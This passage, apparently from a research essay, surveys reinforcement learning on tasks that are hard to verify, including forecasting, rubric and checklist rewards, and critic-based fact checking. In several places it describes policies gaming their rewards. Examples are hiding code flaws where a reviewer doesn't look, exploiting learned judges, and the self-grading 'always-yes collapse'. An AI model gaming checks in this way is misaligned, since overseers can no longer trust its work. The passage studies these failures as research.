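### How training could spread outwards

The most ambitious claim of the gradient view is that training on cheap checks will itself make other checks cheaper. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train a model on tasks with cheap checks, such as mathematics and code.
2. The model gets better at the work that checking involves, such as writing tests, building simulators, finding evidence and comparing answers with references.
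3. Developers use the model to prepare and run checks for tasks that were previously too expensive.
4. They confirm that the new checks are reliable enough to train on.
5. They train on the new tasks, get a stronger model and repeat the process.

Developers already do the first step routinely. The second depends on skills carrying over from solving problems to checking answers, which is plausible for writing tests, since that is itself programming. The third has precedents. The Olmo 3 team had a language model write some of its tests, and AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade qualities hard to put into an evaluator, such as a program's simplicity. Catalini and colleagues claim more generally that AI is "an engine for expanding measurement itself", because it turns unstructured information into data that other systems can use.

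The fourth step is the least certain. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence", because the two systems can have the same blind spots. Suppose a policy makes a certain kind of mistake in 10% of its answers. A judge that misses one in ten of these mistakes will wrongly pass 1% of all answers. If the judge was built from a similar model and misses eight in ten, it will wrongly pass 8% of all answers, and training will then make the mistake more common.

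Finding out how often the judge is wrong requires the better, more expensive check it was supposed to replace. To be 95% confident that a judge wrongly passes fewer than one in a thousand answers, a developer would need an expert to examine about 3,000 of its verdicts and find no such error. If each legal memo took an hour to check, a large company could afford the 3,000 hours of expert time, though it would have to repeat some of the work as the policy changed. To audit a judge of diets this way, however, it would have to run thousands of trials.

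Delay also hinders the third step. A stronger model can design a trial and analyse its results faster, but the volunteers still have to follow the diet for years unless something that can be measured sooner predicts the outcome. In a second version of his post, published alongside *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei extends his law to finding catalysts and designing faster cars, provided people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators. Novikov and colleagues likewise put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

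The boundary could therefore move outwards quickly for tasks where the main expense is expert labour, and slowly for tasks where the main expense is waiting for results. It could also move back. zby points out that people should rely less on a check that turns out to be wrong, such as a test that keeps passing while quality falls. Catalini and colleagues are pessimistic about the overall direction. In their model, the range of tasks that AI can do cheaply grows faster than the range that people can afford to verify, so companies have a growing incentive to use work that nobody has properly checked.

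### Weaknesses in the evidence

Wei's evidence for his law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four of his properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely adopt benchmarks that are hard to check, we can't tell from benchmark results how much models have improved on hard-to-check tasks. Training is also biased toward verifiable tasks. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make a task verifiable if they possibly can, and says that most of its examples were chosen partly because they could be made verifiable.

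An earlier essay by Wei gives evidence that fits the law less well. He writes that language models got good at summarisation and translation before researchers could develop good tests for those tasks, so researchers stopped measuring them. Models evidently improved at these tasks without reliable automatic checks, presumably by learning from human text. The law is about how easy a task is to train on, and it could still hold for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't fully explain which abilities AI acquires.

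Wei gives no measurements to support the word "proportional". Showing proportionality would require a scale for verifiability, a scale for ease of training, and evidence that doubling one doubles the other. Taken literally, the claim also conflicts with how GRPO works, since a policy learns nothing from a problem it never solves, however good the answer key is. A more defensible claim is that checks that are more accurate and take less effort make training easier on tasks the policy can already sometimes do.

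Developers' priorities could also explain part of the pattern. Karpathy said in his talk that models' strengths seem to depend on some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His example was chess, at which OpenAI's models improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributed the improvement to someone's decision to add a large amount of chess data before reinforcement learning began. Code is easy to check, but it is also valuable to AI companies, so they build more training tasks for it. If developers put more effort into tasks that are easy to check, the gap in results will look larger than verification cost alone would make it.

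### What the gradient view predicts

If the gradient view is right, the gains from equal spending on training should shrink smoothly as verification cost rises. A developer with $1 million to spend on verdicts at ten cents each could grade all 5.3 million rollouts of a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. At a dollar each it could grade about a fifth of them, and at $100 only 10,000. The gains should not change abruptly at the point where exact checks are no longer available, provided that the comparison counts the errors of less exact checks as part of their cost.

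A sharp drop in gains wouldn't necessarily refute the gradient view, because a policy may need some minimum number of rollouts before it improves at all. The better test is whether the drop moves. If a trustworthy check comes to need half the resources, or a new model learns from half as many rollouts, performance should start to improve on tasks just beyond the old limit. If there are two distinct kinds of task, the drop should stay at the last task with an exact check, however few resources the other checks need.

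The gradient view also implies that tasks with the same overall verification cost should respond similarly to training, whatever makes them hard to verify. One such task might have an accurate check that takes a month, and another a quick check that is often wrong. If the policy learns the first task slowly but well, and learns to pass the second task's check with wrong answers, then a single scale of verification cost omits an important difference between the tasks.

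## The case that tasks are hard to verify for different reasons

People who hold the *several-kinds view* think "hard to verify" is one label for several unrelated problems. They compare sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Ravens have a lot in common, but non-ravens include penguins and hummingbirds, so you learn almost nothing about a bird from knowing it isn't a raven. Likewise, a legal brief, a five-year forecast and a piece of personal advice all lack a quick, exact check, but a developer training on them would face a different obstacle with each.

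Supporters of this view also reject a single scale of verification cost, because a remedy for one obstacle may not help with another. Some expect AI to automate a task much sooner if expense is the only obstacle to verifying it. *Benchmarking real work*, an essay on evaluating AI, draws a related distinction. It calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell whether a clear goal was met.

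### Expensive verdicts and late verdicts

To check a legal brief with 100 citations, a lawyer has to open every cited case and confirm that it supports the sentence that relies on it. At six minutes per citation, this takes ten hours, but the result is clear. Spending more money can speed up the check, since ten lawyers could finish in an hour. Software that found the relevant passages would reduce the cost.

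Suppose a coating is meant to keep steel from rusting outdoors for six months. Inspecting the steel plate afterwards takes almost no effort, and everyone will agree on whether it has rusted. But the test still takes six months, however many chemists work on it.

The wait matters because each step of reinforcement learning should start from the policy that the last step produced. If every update has to wait for its verdicts, the number of updates in a year falls quickly as the wait grows. The figures below exclude the time the policy takes to write its answers, and use DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps as an example of a long run.

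| Wait for each verdict | Successive updates in a year | Time for 10,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| One second | About 31.5 million | 2.9 hours |
| One day | 365 | 28 years |
| Six months | 2 | 5,200 years |

A developer could test thousands of coatings at once, which would make each update better informed. If the policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance. But there would still be only two updates a year, and GRPO limits how far each one can move the policy. All the attempts in a single batch also come from the same starting policy, however large the batch is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's later rollouts came from a policy that earlier updates had improved, so problems that were too hard at the start could become useful for training later.

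The developer could also start a new batch every day without waiting for the previous one. After six months, verdicts would arrive daily. But every attempt from the first six months would come from the untrained policy, so every verdict in the first year would be about that policy's answers. If the first update taught the policy a bad habit, the developer would have to wait another six months for the first evidence of it.

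### Training on events that have already happened

Researchers have found a way around part of this problem in forecasting. A model states the probability *p* that an event will happen, and the event later shows how good the forecast was. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event's real chance is *q*, the average score is

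(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The policy therefore does best by reporting the real chance. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove.

Forecasting has an advantage over testing coatings, since a single election result can grade any number of forecasts of that election. A language model also learns about the world only up to some date, so it can be trained to forecast later events whose outcomes people already know. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider waiting for events to happen too slow for training, so in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* they had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions with known answers.

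*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 such events. The policy received only news from before each forecast date, and a separate language model used later news to determine what had happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the untrained model's Brier score was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Training lowered the score to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. At 32 events per update, one pass through the data takes 160 updates. If each update had waited two weeks for its events, the pass would have taken more than six years.

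Larger models have benefited too. Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, reported in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 past questions. On a scale where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. It gained only 3 points without Mantic's background research and forecasting tools.

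With this shortcut, the answers can leak into training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The material given to the model may contain later information, or the model may have learned the outcome before the forecasting exercise began. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer outright. When they left these leaks in the training questions, the policy became a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

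Outcomes also involve chance, which changes how the training algorithm should work. For example, an event might have a true probability of 90%, and two rollouts might forecast 85% and 95%. If the event happens, the 95% forecast scores slightly better, and the advantages are +0.01 for it and −0.01 for the other, provided the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the event doesn't happen, the 85% forecast scores much better, and the advantages are +0.09 for it and −0.09 for the other. Because the first case is nine times as likely, the updates cancel on average and the policy stays near 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into +1 or −1, so the nine updates in ten that favour 95% are each as strong as the one that favours 85%, and the policy becomes overconfident.

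Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that the same division can distort forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. In their experiments, it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the policy rated most likely was right. They also got more training from each late verdict by having the policy forecast the same event on several dates, using the news available on each date, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. On their main test, training improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for spreading the probability evenly over the options.

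All of these runs used events that had already happened. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used events that had not. Every evening, the system gave the policy 500 questions about the next day, such as how hot it would get in Dallas, and stored four rollouts for each. It collected the results a day later and updated the policy. Over five days of observation, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because their results were not available in time. Eight daily rounds of training improved the forecasts of three small models. This is good evidence that delayed rewards can train a policy, but the delay was short because the researchers chose questions that would be settled the next day.

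Past events can't supply every kind of late verdict either. The forecast must start after the model's knowledge ends, and the outcome must already be known. Training on five-year forecasts would therefore require a model that knew nothing about the last five years. Some verdicts never arrive at all. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander asks whether AI can handle conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody will see what would have happened if the other had won. Choosing between two research programmes raises the same problem.

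AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best people on ordinary questions. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Training on outcomes should not get most of the credit for this progress. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that the most successful systems so far had combined general-purpose models with good background research, and that as far as it knew, those models had no special training in forecasting.

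### Verdicts on which competent people disagree

Two experienced surgeons may agree that an operation carries a 20% risk of death and otherwise gives the patient about ten more years, yet disagree about whether to recommend it because they weigh the risk differently. Hospital records might resolve a disagreement about the 20%, but neither records nor waiting longer can show how much risk is worth taking.

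Suppose 60% of competent advisers would recommend the operation and 40% would advise against it. If a random adviser grades each rollout, recommending it earns an average reward of 0.6 and advising against it earns 0.4. The policy gets the most reward by recommending the operation to everyone, and hiring more advisers wouldn't change that.

A developer can get more agreement by narrowing the task, for example by asking for advice to a patient who cares above all about surviving the next year. Most surgeons might then give the same verdict. But someone had to choose that priority rather than measure it. For a model that advises many people, it may be better to train it to find out what each person wants, which is a different task from giving the majority's advice.

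### Checks that someone is trying to pass

AI safety researchers have long argued over whether checking work is generally easier than doing it. One sceptical argument is that checking can be impossible in general even when producing an example is trivial. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes running, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

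The optimists answer that nobody has to accept an arbitrary example. If it isn't obvious that a program halts, the person who asked for it can request a clearer one. They also argue from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often uncover fraud with much less effort than it took to commit. The sceptics reply that reviewers and investigators are allowed to miss things, and that reviewing would be much harder if a reviewer had to catch every error. Asking for a clearer answer also gives little protection against a system that searches for answers that seem clear but are wrong.

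Security flaws show where the two sides disagree. If someone points to a flaw in a program, others can usually confirm it by carrying out the attack. Showing that a program has no flaws is much harder, because a defender has to consider every place where one could be. The optimists would therefore use AI systems to find flaws and leave people to confirm them. The sceptics object that repairing every known flaw doesn't show that none remain. The fact that we rarely see flaws that experts can't recognise isn't reassuring either, because we wouldn't notice them. A fairer test would use programs with known flaws and measure how much time and expertise people need to find them.

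In reinforcement learning, exploitable errors create the same problem. A code reviewer might check 99 parts of a program reliably but never look properly at the hundredth. If flaws occur at random, the reviewer misses 1% of them. But a policy rewarded for code that passes review can learn to leave its flaws in the hundredth part, where the reviewer misses all of them.

### Checks that exist only during training

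Yegon Kim's essay *Rethinking Verifiability* divides tasks by who has the information needed to check an answer, and when. In some tasks, the model can check its work as it goes, such as a programming task that includes tests. In others, the developer has the information during training but the model never sees it. For example, a program with the answer key can mark an AIME problem instantly, but checking an answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem.

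People call both kinds of problem verifiable, but the difference matters once training is over. If a model is right on 20% of its attempts, twenty independent attempts will include at least one right answer 99% of the time. A model with good tests can run them and submit the attempt that passes, but without them it has to rely on its own judgement to pick an answer. Forecasting is an extreme case, since the outcome can be used to grade the model in training but isn't known yet when someone needs the forecast.

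Kim points out that the two situations can be combined. A policy may train on programming problems with complete tests and later have to work out suitable tests from a user's written instructions. These tests will be less reliable, but the policy can still use them to reject some bad attempts. Parts of a problem may also be easier to check reliably than the whole, so a model could set up its own checks for them. For instance, a lawyer writing a brief can confirm that every cited case exists even if nobody can predict whether the judge will find the argument persuasive.

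A task can also seem unverifiable because models are still bad at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from a three-year period to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models did so badly that their work contained nothing a check could score. Anyone who had tried to build a check at the time might have thought the task itself was unverifiable.

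### Whether one scale can cover all of this

Defenders of the gradient view can treat expense, delay, disagreement and exploitable errors as parts of one overall verification cost, rather than as separate kinds of obstacle. Wei already includes agreement, speed and noise among his five properties of a verifiable task. Developers do trade some of these obstacles against each other. A laboratory that can't wait six months for steel to rust can buy a chamber that sprays it with salt water and get a result in days. It then has to pay for the chamber and accept some error, because the chamber doesn't perfectly predict what happens outdoors.

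This answer works well for expense and fairly well for delay, where it depends on finding a good substitute for the real result. It fails for disagreement about values, because spending more money doesn't make people agree. An expert's reference answer can make graders agree on whether a response matches it, but another expert might have written a different reference. Calling the cost of verifying such a task infinite would put a break in the scale, and the two-camp view is that such a break exists.

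Exploitable errors cause a different problem for the single scale. Its supporters want to place each task on it, but the effort a trustworthy check takes also depends on the policy. A judge that is adequate for a weak policy may be useless against a stronger one that has trained against it for longer, so the same task can come to take more effort to verify.

A weakness of the several-kinds view is that many tasks have more than one obstacle. A research proposal takes hours to read, may take ten years to prove right or wrong, divides experts in the meantime and can impress reviewers by being well written. If supporters can add another kind whenever a task doesn't fit, the view can explain any result and so predicts nothing. It is useful only if supporters can predict which remedy will work for which obstacle. For example, paying for more expert hours should help a great deal with legal citations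 but hardly at all with the surgeons' disagreement.

### What the three views predict

| Question | Two-camp view | Gradient view | Several-kinds view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rubrics and LLM judges train a policy where no exact check exists? | Briefly, until the policy learns to exploit them | Yes, to the extent that their verdicts are trustworthy | Yes where checking was only expensive, much less where competent people disagree |
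| What happens when checking mathematical proofs gets cheaper? | A jump once an exact checker is available | Steady progress as the cost falls | Fast progress on proofs, with little bearing on late or disputed verdicts |
| How much verifier error can training tolerate? | Little from a learned judge in a long run | More error does more damage, without a sharp limit | It depends on whether the policy can exploit the errors |
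| What does a more expensive verifier buy? | Little, unless it makes the check exact | Better training wherever it makes verdicts more reliable | A lot against expense, almost nothing against disagreement |
| Does training on cheap checks improve other work? | Not much | Yes, and it also makes other checks cheaper | More where a right answer exists than where people want different things |
| Does AI progress follow verification cost? | A sharp drop after the last task with an exact check | A smooth decline as cost rises | Only loosely, since tasks with equal costs can have different obstacles |

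## Building rewards for tasks with no exact check

Developers have tried several ways to train on tasks that no program can grade exactly. The methods differ mainly in what someone has to supply beforehand, such as a reference answer for every question or a list of things a good answer should do.

### Comparing answers with a reference

Many exam questions have a right answer that students can word in different ways. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a rule could check the answers to only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, and to 45.4% of the questions from college exams in at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics. The college exam questions were originally multiple choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

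For the other questions, they trained a small verifier with 7 billion parameters. They first ran a round of reinforcement learning in which a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each answer matched an expert's reference. They then trained the small verifier on the resulting 160,000 verdicts, so nobody had to label answers by hand. The small verifier takes the question, the reference and the end of the rollout, and outputs yes or no. The reward can be either this verdict or the probability the verifier assigns to yes, so a doubtful match might receive a reward of 0.6.

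The method assumes that it is easier to compare an answer with a reference than to judge it without one. *CAPE* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, models from different companies, were given the references and agreed almost perfectly on which answers were right.

On the college questions, the policy scored 15.0% before training, 24.2% after training with a string-matching rule, and 31.2% after training with the small verifier's probabilities. The last score was slightly higher than the one from training with the 72B judge itself. Su and colleagues report gains of up to 8.0% over much larger open models.

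They also tested what happens as training continues on more questions, with these scores on the college exams:

| Training questions | String-matching rule | Small verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 40,000 | 24.0% | 32.4% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 80,000 | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

The fixed program failed in the longer run, while the learned judge kept working. But the program only checked whether the answer contained the reference text, which is a poor check when the wording can vary. So although the result looks like the reverse of what the two-camp view predicts, it doesn't count against exact checks. It shows that a verifier isn't safe to train against just because it is a fixed program.

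The test scores may be inflated because Qwen2.5-72B graded the answers and the small verifier was trained on that model's judgments. If Qwen2.5-72B tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy could have learned to produce such answers, which could then have been marked correct in the test as well. The agreement with GPT-4o makes a large distortion less likely, but the two models could make the same errors.

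### Rewarding the probability of the reference

A developer with reference answers can also do without a verifier. In VeriFree, a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy reasons about a question as usual. The training software then replaces the policy's answer with the reference and calculates how probable that reference was, given the reasoning. That probability is the reward:

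R(z) = π(y* | x, z)

Here *x* is the question, *z* is the reasoning, *y\** is the reference answer and π is the policy.

Suppose that after some reasoning, the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time. A checker that requires an exact match would give a reward of 1 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always gives 0.3, the probability itself. Zhou and colleagues proved that if only one wording counts as correct, the two rewards produce the same update on average, and VeriFree's update is never noisier. VeriFree can also learn from a question on which every rollout fails, because reasoning that makes the reference answer 5% likely gets a higher reward than reasoning that makes it 1% likely.

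The VeriFree experiments used about 61,000 training questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training the same model with a small model verifier raised it to 65.9%. For two smaller models, the methods scored within half a point of each other. VeriFree's main advantage is therefore that it gets similar results without running a second model during training.

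The method has trouble with answers that can take several forms. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads the policy to write "1.6" gets little reward, although the answer is right. Adding equivalent reference answers to a set of mathematics problems improved results slightly. Zhou and colleagues also trained on data that included longer references and got similar scores, but they again used multiple-choice tests to measure them.

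The probability of a much longer reference is too small to be a useful reward. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53, but a 300-token proof has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so every rollout would receive almost no reward. The logarithm of that probability is −31.6, which is still easy to compare between rollouts.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes JEPO, which uses this logarithm as the reward for the reasoning. JEPO also trains the policy to write the reference after each piece of reasoning, as in ordinary supervised training. The aim is to raise the reference's average probability over all the reasoning the policy might produce, but taking the logarithm for each rollout separately only approximates this. If two rollouts make the reference 50% and 0.5% likely, the logarithm of the average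 is −1.38, but the average of the logarithms is −3.00, so one bad rollout counts heavily. A version of JEPO that averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm worked better on mathematics problems.

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on three kinds of data. On problems with short answers, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with an answer checker. Another set had about 22,000 problems, and the checker couldn't handle at least 40% of the answers. JEPO could learn from all of these problems, and it scored slightly higher than the checker-based method when an LLM judge helped grade the test.

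The third kind was mathematical proofs, where the reference is a whole proof. Tang and colleagues measured only how probable the trained model made the reference proofs in a test set, because long answers are hard to grade even for the strongest models. JEPO did better on this measure than supervised training alone. But a model can make a known proof more probable without getting better at writing correct proofs, and nobody checked the proofs it wrote. The results on the 22,000 problems show that accuracy and probability don't always rise together, since reinforcement learning with the checker made the model more accurate there without making the reference answers more probable. The supervised part of JEPO also accounted for much of JEPO's result on proofs, since the model ended at a worse level without it.

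When Zhou and colleagues tried JEPO on their own questions, the policy's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, and the model did worse than before training. They suspect that the supervised part of JEPO caused this. If the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples but the reference answer is six, JEPO still trains the policy to write "six" after that reasoning, which teaches it that its answer need not follow from its reasoning. VeriFree also has a supervised part, but gives it little weight when the reasoning makes the reference answer unlikely. With cleaner mathematics data, JEPO scored 83.0% on a standard test and VeriFree scored 84.6%, so noise in the original questions may explain much of JEPO's failure.

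### Grading with rubrics

For a request such as "help me plan a difficult conversation with my father", there may be no reference answer to compare with. A developer can still write down what a good response should do and what it should avoid. A common way to turn such a rubric into a reward is

r = Σ w_j V_j / Σ (positive w_j)

where *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *V_j* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Faults have negative weights. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights means that a response with every merit and no faults earns 1.

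For example, a rubric for a medical answer might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about other medicines, and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that recommends both urgent care and an unsafe dose gets 1 point out of a maximum of 8, a score of (5 − 4)/(5 + 3) = 0.125. Without the unsafe dose, it would score 0.625. Whoever writes the rubric chooses the weights by judging how much each criterion matters. If the unsafe dose had a weight of −1, the same response would score 0.5.

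Gunjal and colleagues introduced a widely used method of this kind, Rubrics as Rewards. A judge model, often larger than the policy, uses the question and the rubric to score the response between 0 and 1. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used this method as a baseline for training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short stories. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained policy's win rate against the original Qwen3-4B, as judged by another model, levelled off at around 55% to 65% within a few hundred steps. The policy also repeated phrases more often, and some of its stories contained stray non-English tokens.

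The two-camp view predicts this for a learned judge. Motwani and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they gave the baseline a fair chance by trying nine learning rates and reporting the best result.

### Turning a request into a checklist

A judge that gives one overall score has to weigh many things at once. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method called Soft-RLVR. Before training starts, a language model breaks each request into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. An LLM judge then decides on each requirement separately, and the reward is the fraction that the response meets. For example, if a user asks for a packing list that is in French, has ten items and leaves out electronics, a ten-item list in English with no electronics earns 2/3.

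Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when no rollout meets every requirement. Averaging several verdicts also cancels out some of the judge's random mistakes, if those mistakes are mostly independent. But partial credit also rewards incomplete responses. Dash and colleagues analyse this trade-off by treating full success as the goal and asking how far each kind of reward deviates from it.

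Suppose a request has five requirements, and a response that fails any of them should earn 0. A judge that gives a single verdict and wrongly passes 30% of failing responses has an average squared error of 0.30. Suppose a checklist judge is right about each requirement 90% of the time, and the reward is the share of requirements it marks as met. A response that meets two requirements then earns 0.42 on average, with an average squared error of 0.19. One that meets four earns 0.74 on average, with an error of 0.57. In this example, the checklist is a better reward than the single verdict for poor responses but a worse one for near misses.

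Dash and colleagues tested the method on instructions like those in IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check. They trained the policy with the LLM judge's verdicts and used the program only to measure the results. Checklist rewards raised the IFEval score by up to 11.1 points. This is good evidence that training against a learned judge can produce real improvement, because the policy could not have raised the score by fooling the judge. But these requirements were probably easier for the judge to assess than "be tactful" would be, because a program could check them.

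Dash and colleagues also tried having the policy grade its own responses as it learned. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The same parameters produced both the responses and the grades, so training could raise the reward by making the grading more lenient, and the model came to approve almost everything. They call this "always-yes collapse". To prevent it, they kept training the model on grading examples with known answers and penalised it for approving too much.

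### Checking one doubtful claim

Some long answers consist of many claims that are easy to check individually but take a lot of work to check all together. An eight-sentence biography, for example, can contain about 30 facts. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by checking only one of them.

A second language model, the *critic*, reads the biography and picks out a fact that it predicts is wrong. An outside check, here against Wikipedia, determines whether the fact is wrong. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on the results. A perfect critic would always find an error if there were one, so checking the one fact it picked would be as good as checking every fact.

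The critic has to be much better than chance for this to work. By the end of training, the biographies from the larger of two policies contained about three wrong facts out of 27, so a fact picked at random would expose an error only 11% of the time. For biographies of eight sentences, the results for that policy, Qwen3-8B, were:

| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
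|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | 0 |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | 0 |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC produced slightly more accurate biographies than training that checked every fact, and it used less than a fifth of the checks. The reduction was smaller for shorter, four-sentence biographies, as expected if checking every fact takes more work as length increases. The test covered only 50 people, and the same tool checked facts during training and measured the results, so any consistent errors it made would affect both.

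Wu and colleagues ran two further experiments with a smaller policy. When they replaced the outside check with random verdicts, the policy became slightly worse than before training. When they stopped training the critic, the share of correct facts rose from 0.619 to 0.825, a little higher than with full RLAC, but partly because the policy included fewer facts. Each biography had 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a critic that kept learning.

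RLAC was also tried on programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. Average scores on a set of benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6 for one model and from 50.8 to 53.2 for another. These gains are modest, but training used only 2,000 problems.

RLAC helps most when someone can check any single claim but checking all of them is impractical, as with the 100 citations in a legal brief. It would help less with the brief's persuasiveness, because no outside check can establish whether the critic's complaint was justified.

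### Comparing stories on one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues' own method, Rubric Curriculum RL, is meant for work such as fiction, where no outside check exists. It relies on the generation-verification gap, which they define precisely enough to measure. Let *G* be the average quality of a single answer from a model. Let V^(N) be the average quality of the answer that the same model picks as the best of *N* attempts. The model has a gap if

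V^(N) − G > 0

for some *N*, which means it can recognise answers better than the ones it usually writes. Motwani and colleagues let GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, stand in for the true measure of quality. By that standard, Qwen3-4B already picked better stories than its average when it chose between two, and its choices improved as it had more to choose from. The gap was larger for Qwen3-8B.

They proved that, for a choice between two answers, the gap equals the average difference in quality multiplied by the judge's skill. Skill is the rate at which the judge picks the better answer, minus one half, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. They also showed that whenever the gap is positive, a small enough training step on the judge's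 preferences improves quality.

This explains how such training can stop working. The policy's answers may all become equally good, or the remaining differences may be too subtle for the judge to detect. The policy may also find worse answers that the judge prefers, in which case the gap is negative and further training makes the policy worse. The proof covers only one small training step, so it doesn't guarantee improvement over a long run.

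Rubric Curriculum RL uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Because the copy doesn't change, it can't become more lenient in the way Dash and colleagues observed. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven stories it beats. The eight rewards always average one half, so the policy can't raise the average by making every story look impressive.

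Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. There are 13 in total, and originality comes last. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally. At step 200, for example, a third criterion joins with a weight of 1/2, and the first two have 1/4 each. A story that beats five of its seven rivals on the new criterion, and four and two on the old ones, earns

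(1/2)(5/7) + (1/4)(4/7) + (1/4)(2/7) = 0.57

Motwani and colleagues chose the interval of 100 steps after training models on one criterion alone. The models kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The method tries to move on to another criterion before that decline. Judging each criterion separately also makes the reward more informative. In a simple model of how a judge compares closely matched stories, an overall verdict on 13 equally weighted criteria gives about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone.

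### What the new method achieved

The win rate against the original Qwen3-4B kept rising past 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300, when training ended. The policy's writing also stayed varied, with fewer repeated phrases than the original model's.

GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons, so the human evaluation is more important. Three people with professional experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They didn't favour longer stories, so length, which often sways graders, doesn't explain the result.

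All three evaluators agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had a 70.5% chance of choosing the trained model's story in every pair, they would have agreed on only about 38%. So the evaluators usually judged the same story better, and much of the difference between stories at this level seems to have been skill rather than taste. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether training would help with stories on which good readers disagree.

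Motwani and colleagues also applied the method to HealthBench, a test of health advice, adding a criterion every 50 steps. The score improved by 14.6% on the full test and by 25.4% on a subset whose grading criteria several medical professionals had confirmed. They based their 13 training criteria partly on HealthBench's own rubrics, so the policy was trained on much the same things that the test measures.

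They trained other versions of the policy without pairwise comparison, without the growing list of criteria, or without either:

| Reward | Story win rate against the original model | HealthBench improvement, full test | HealthBench improvement, confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% | (not reported) | (not reported) |
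| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparison | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

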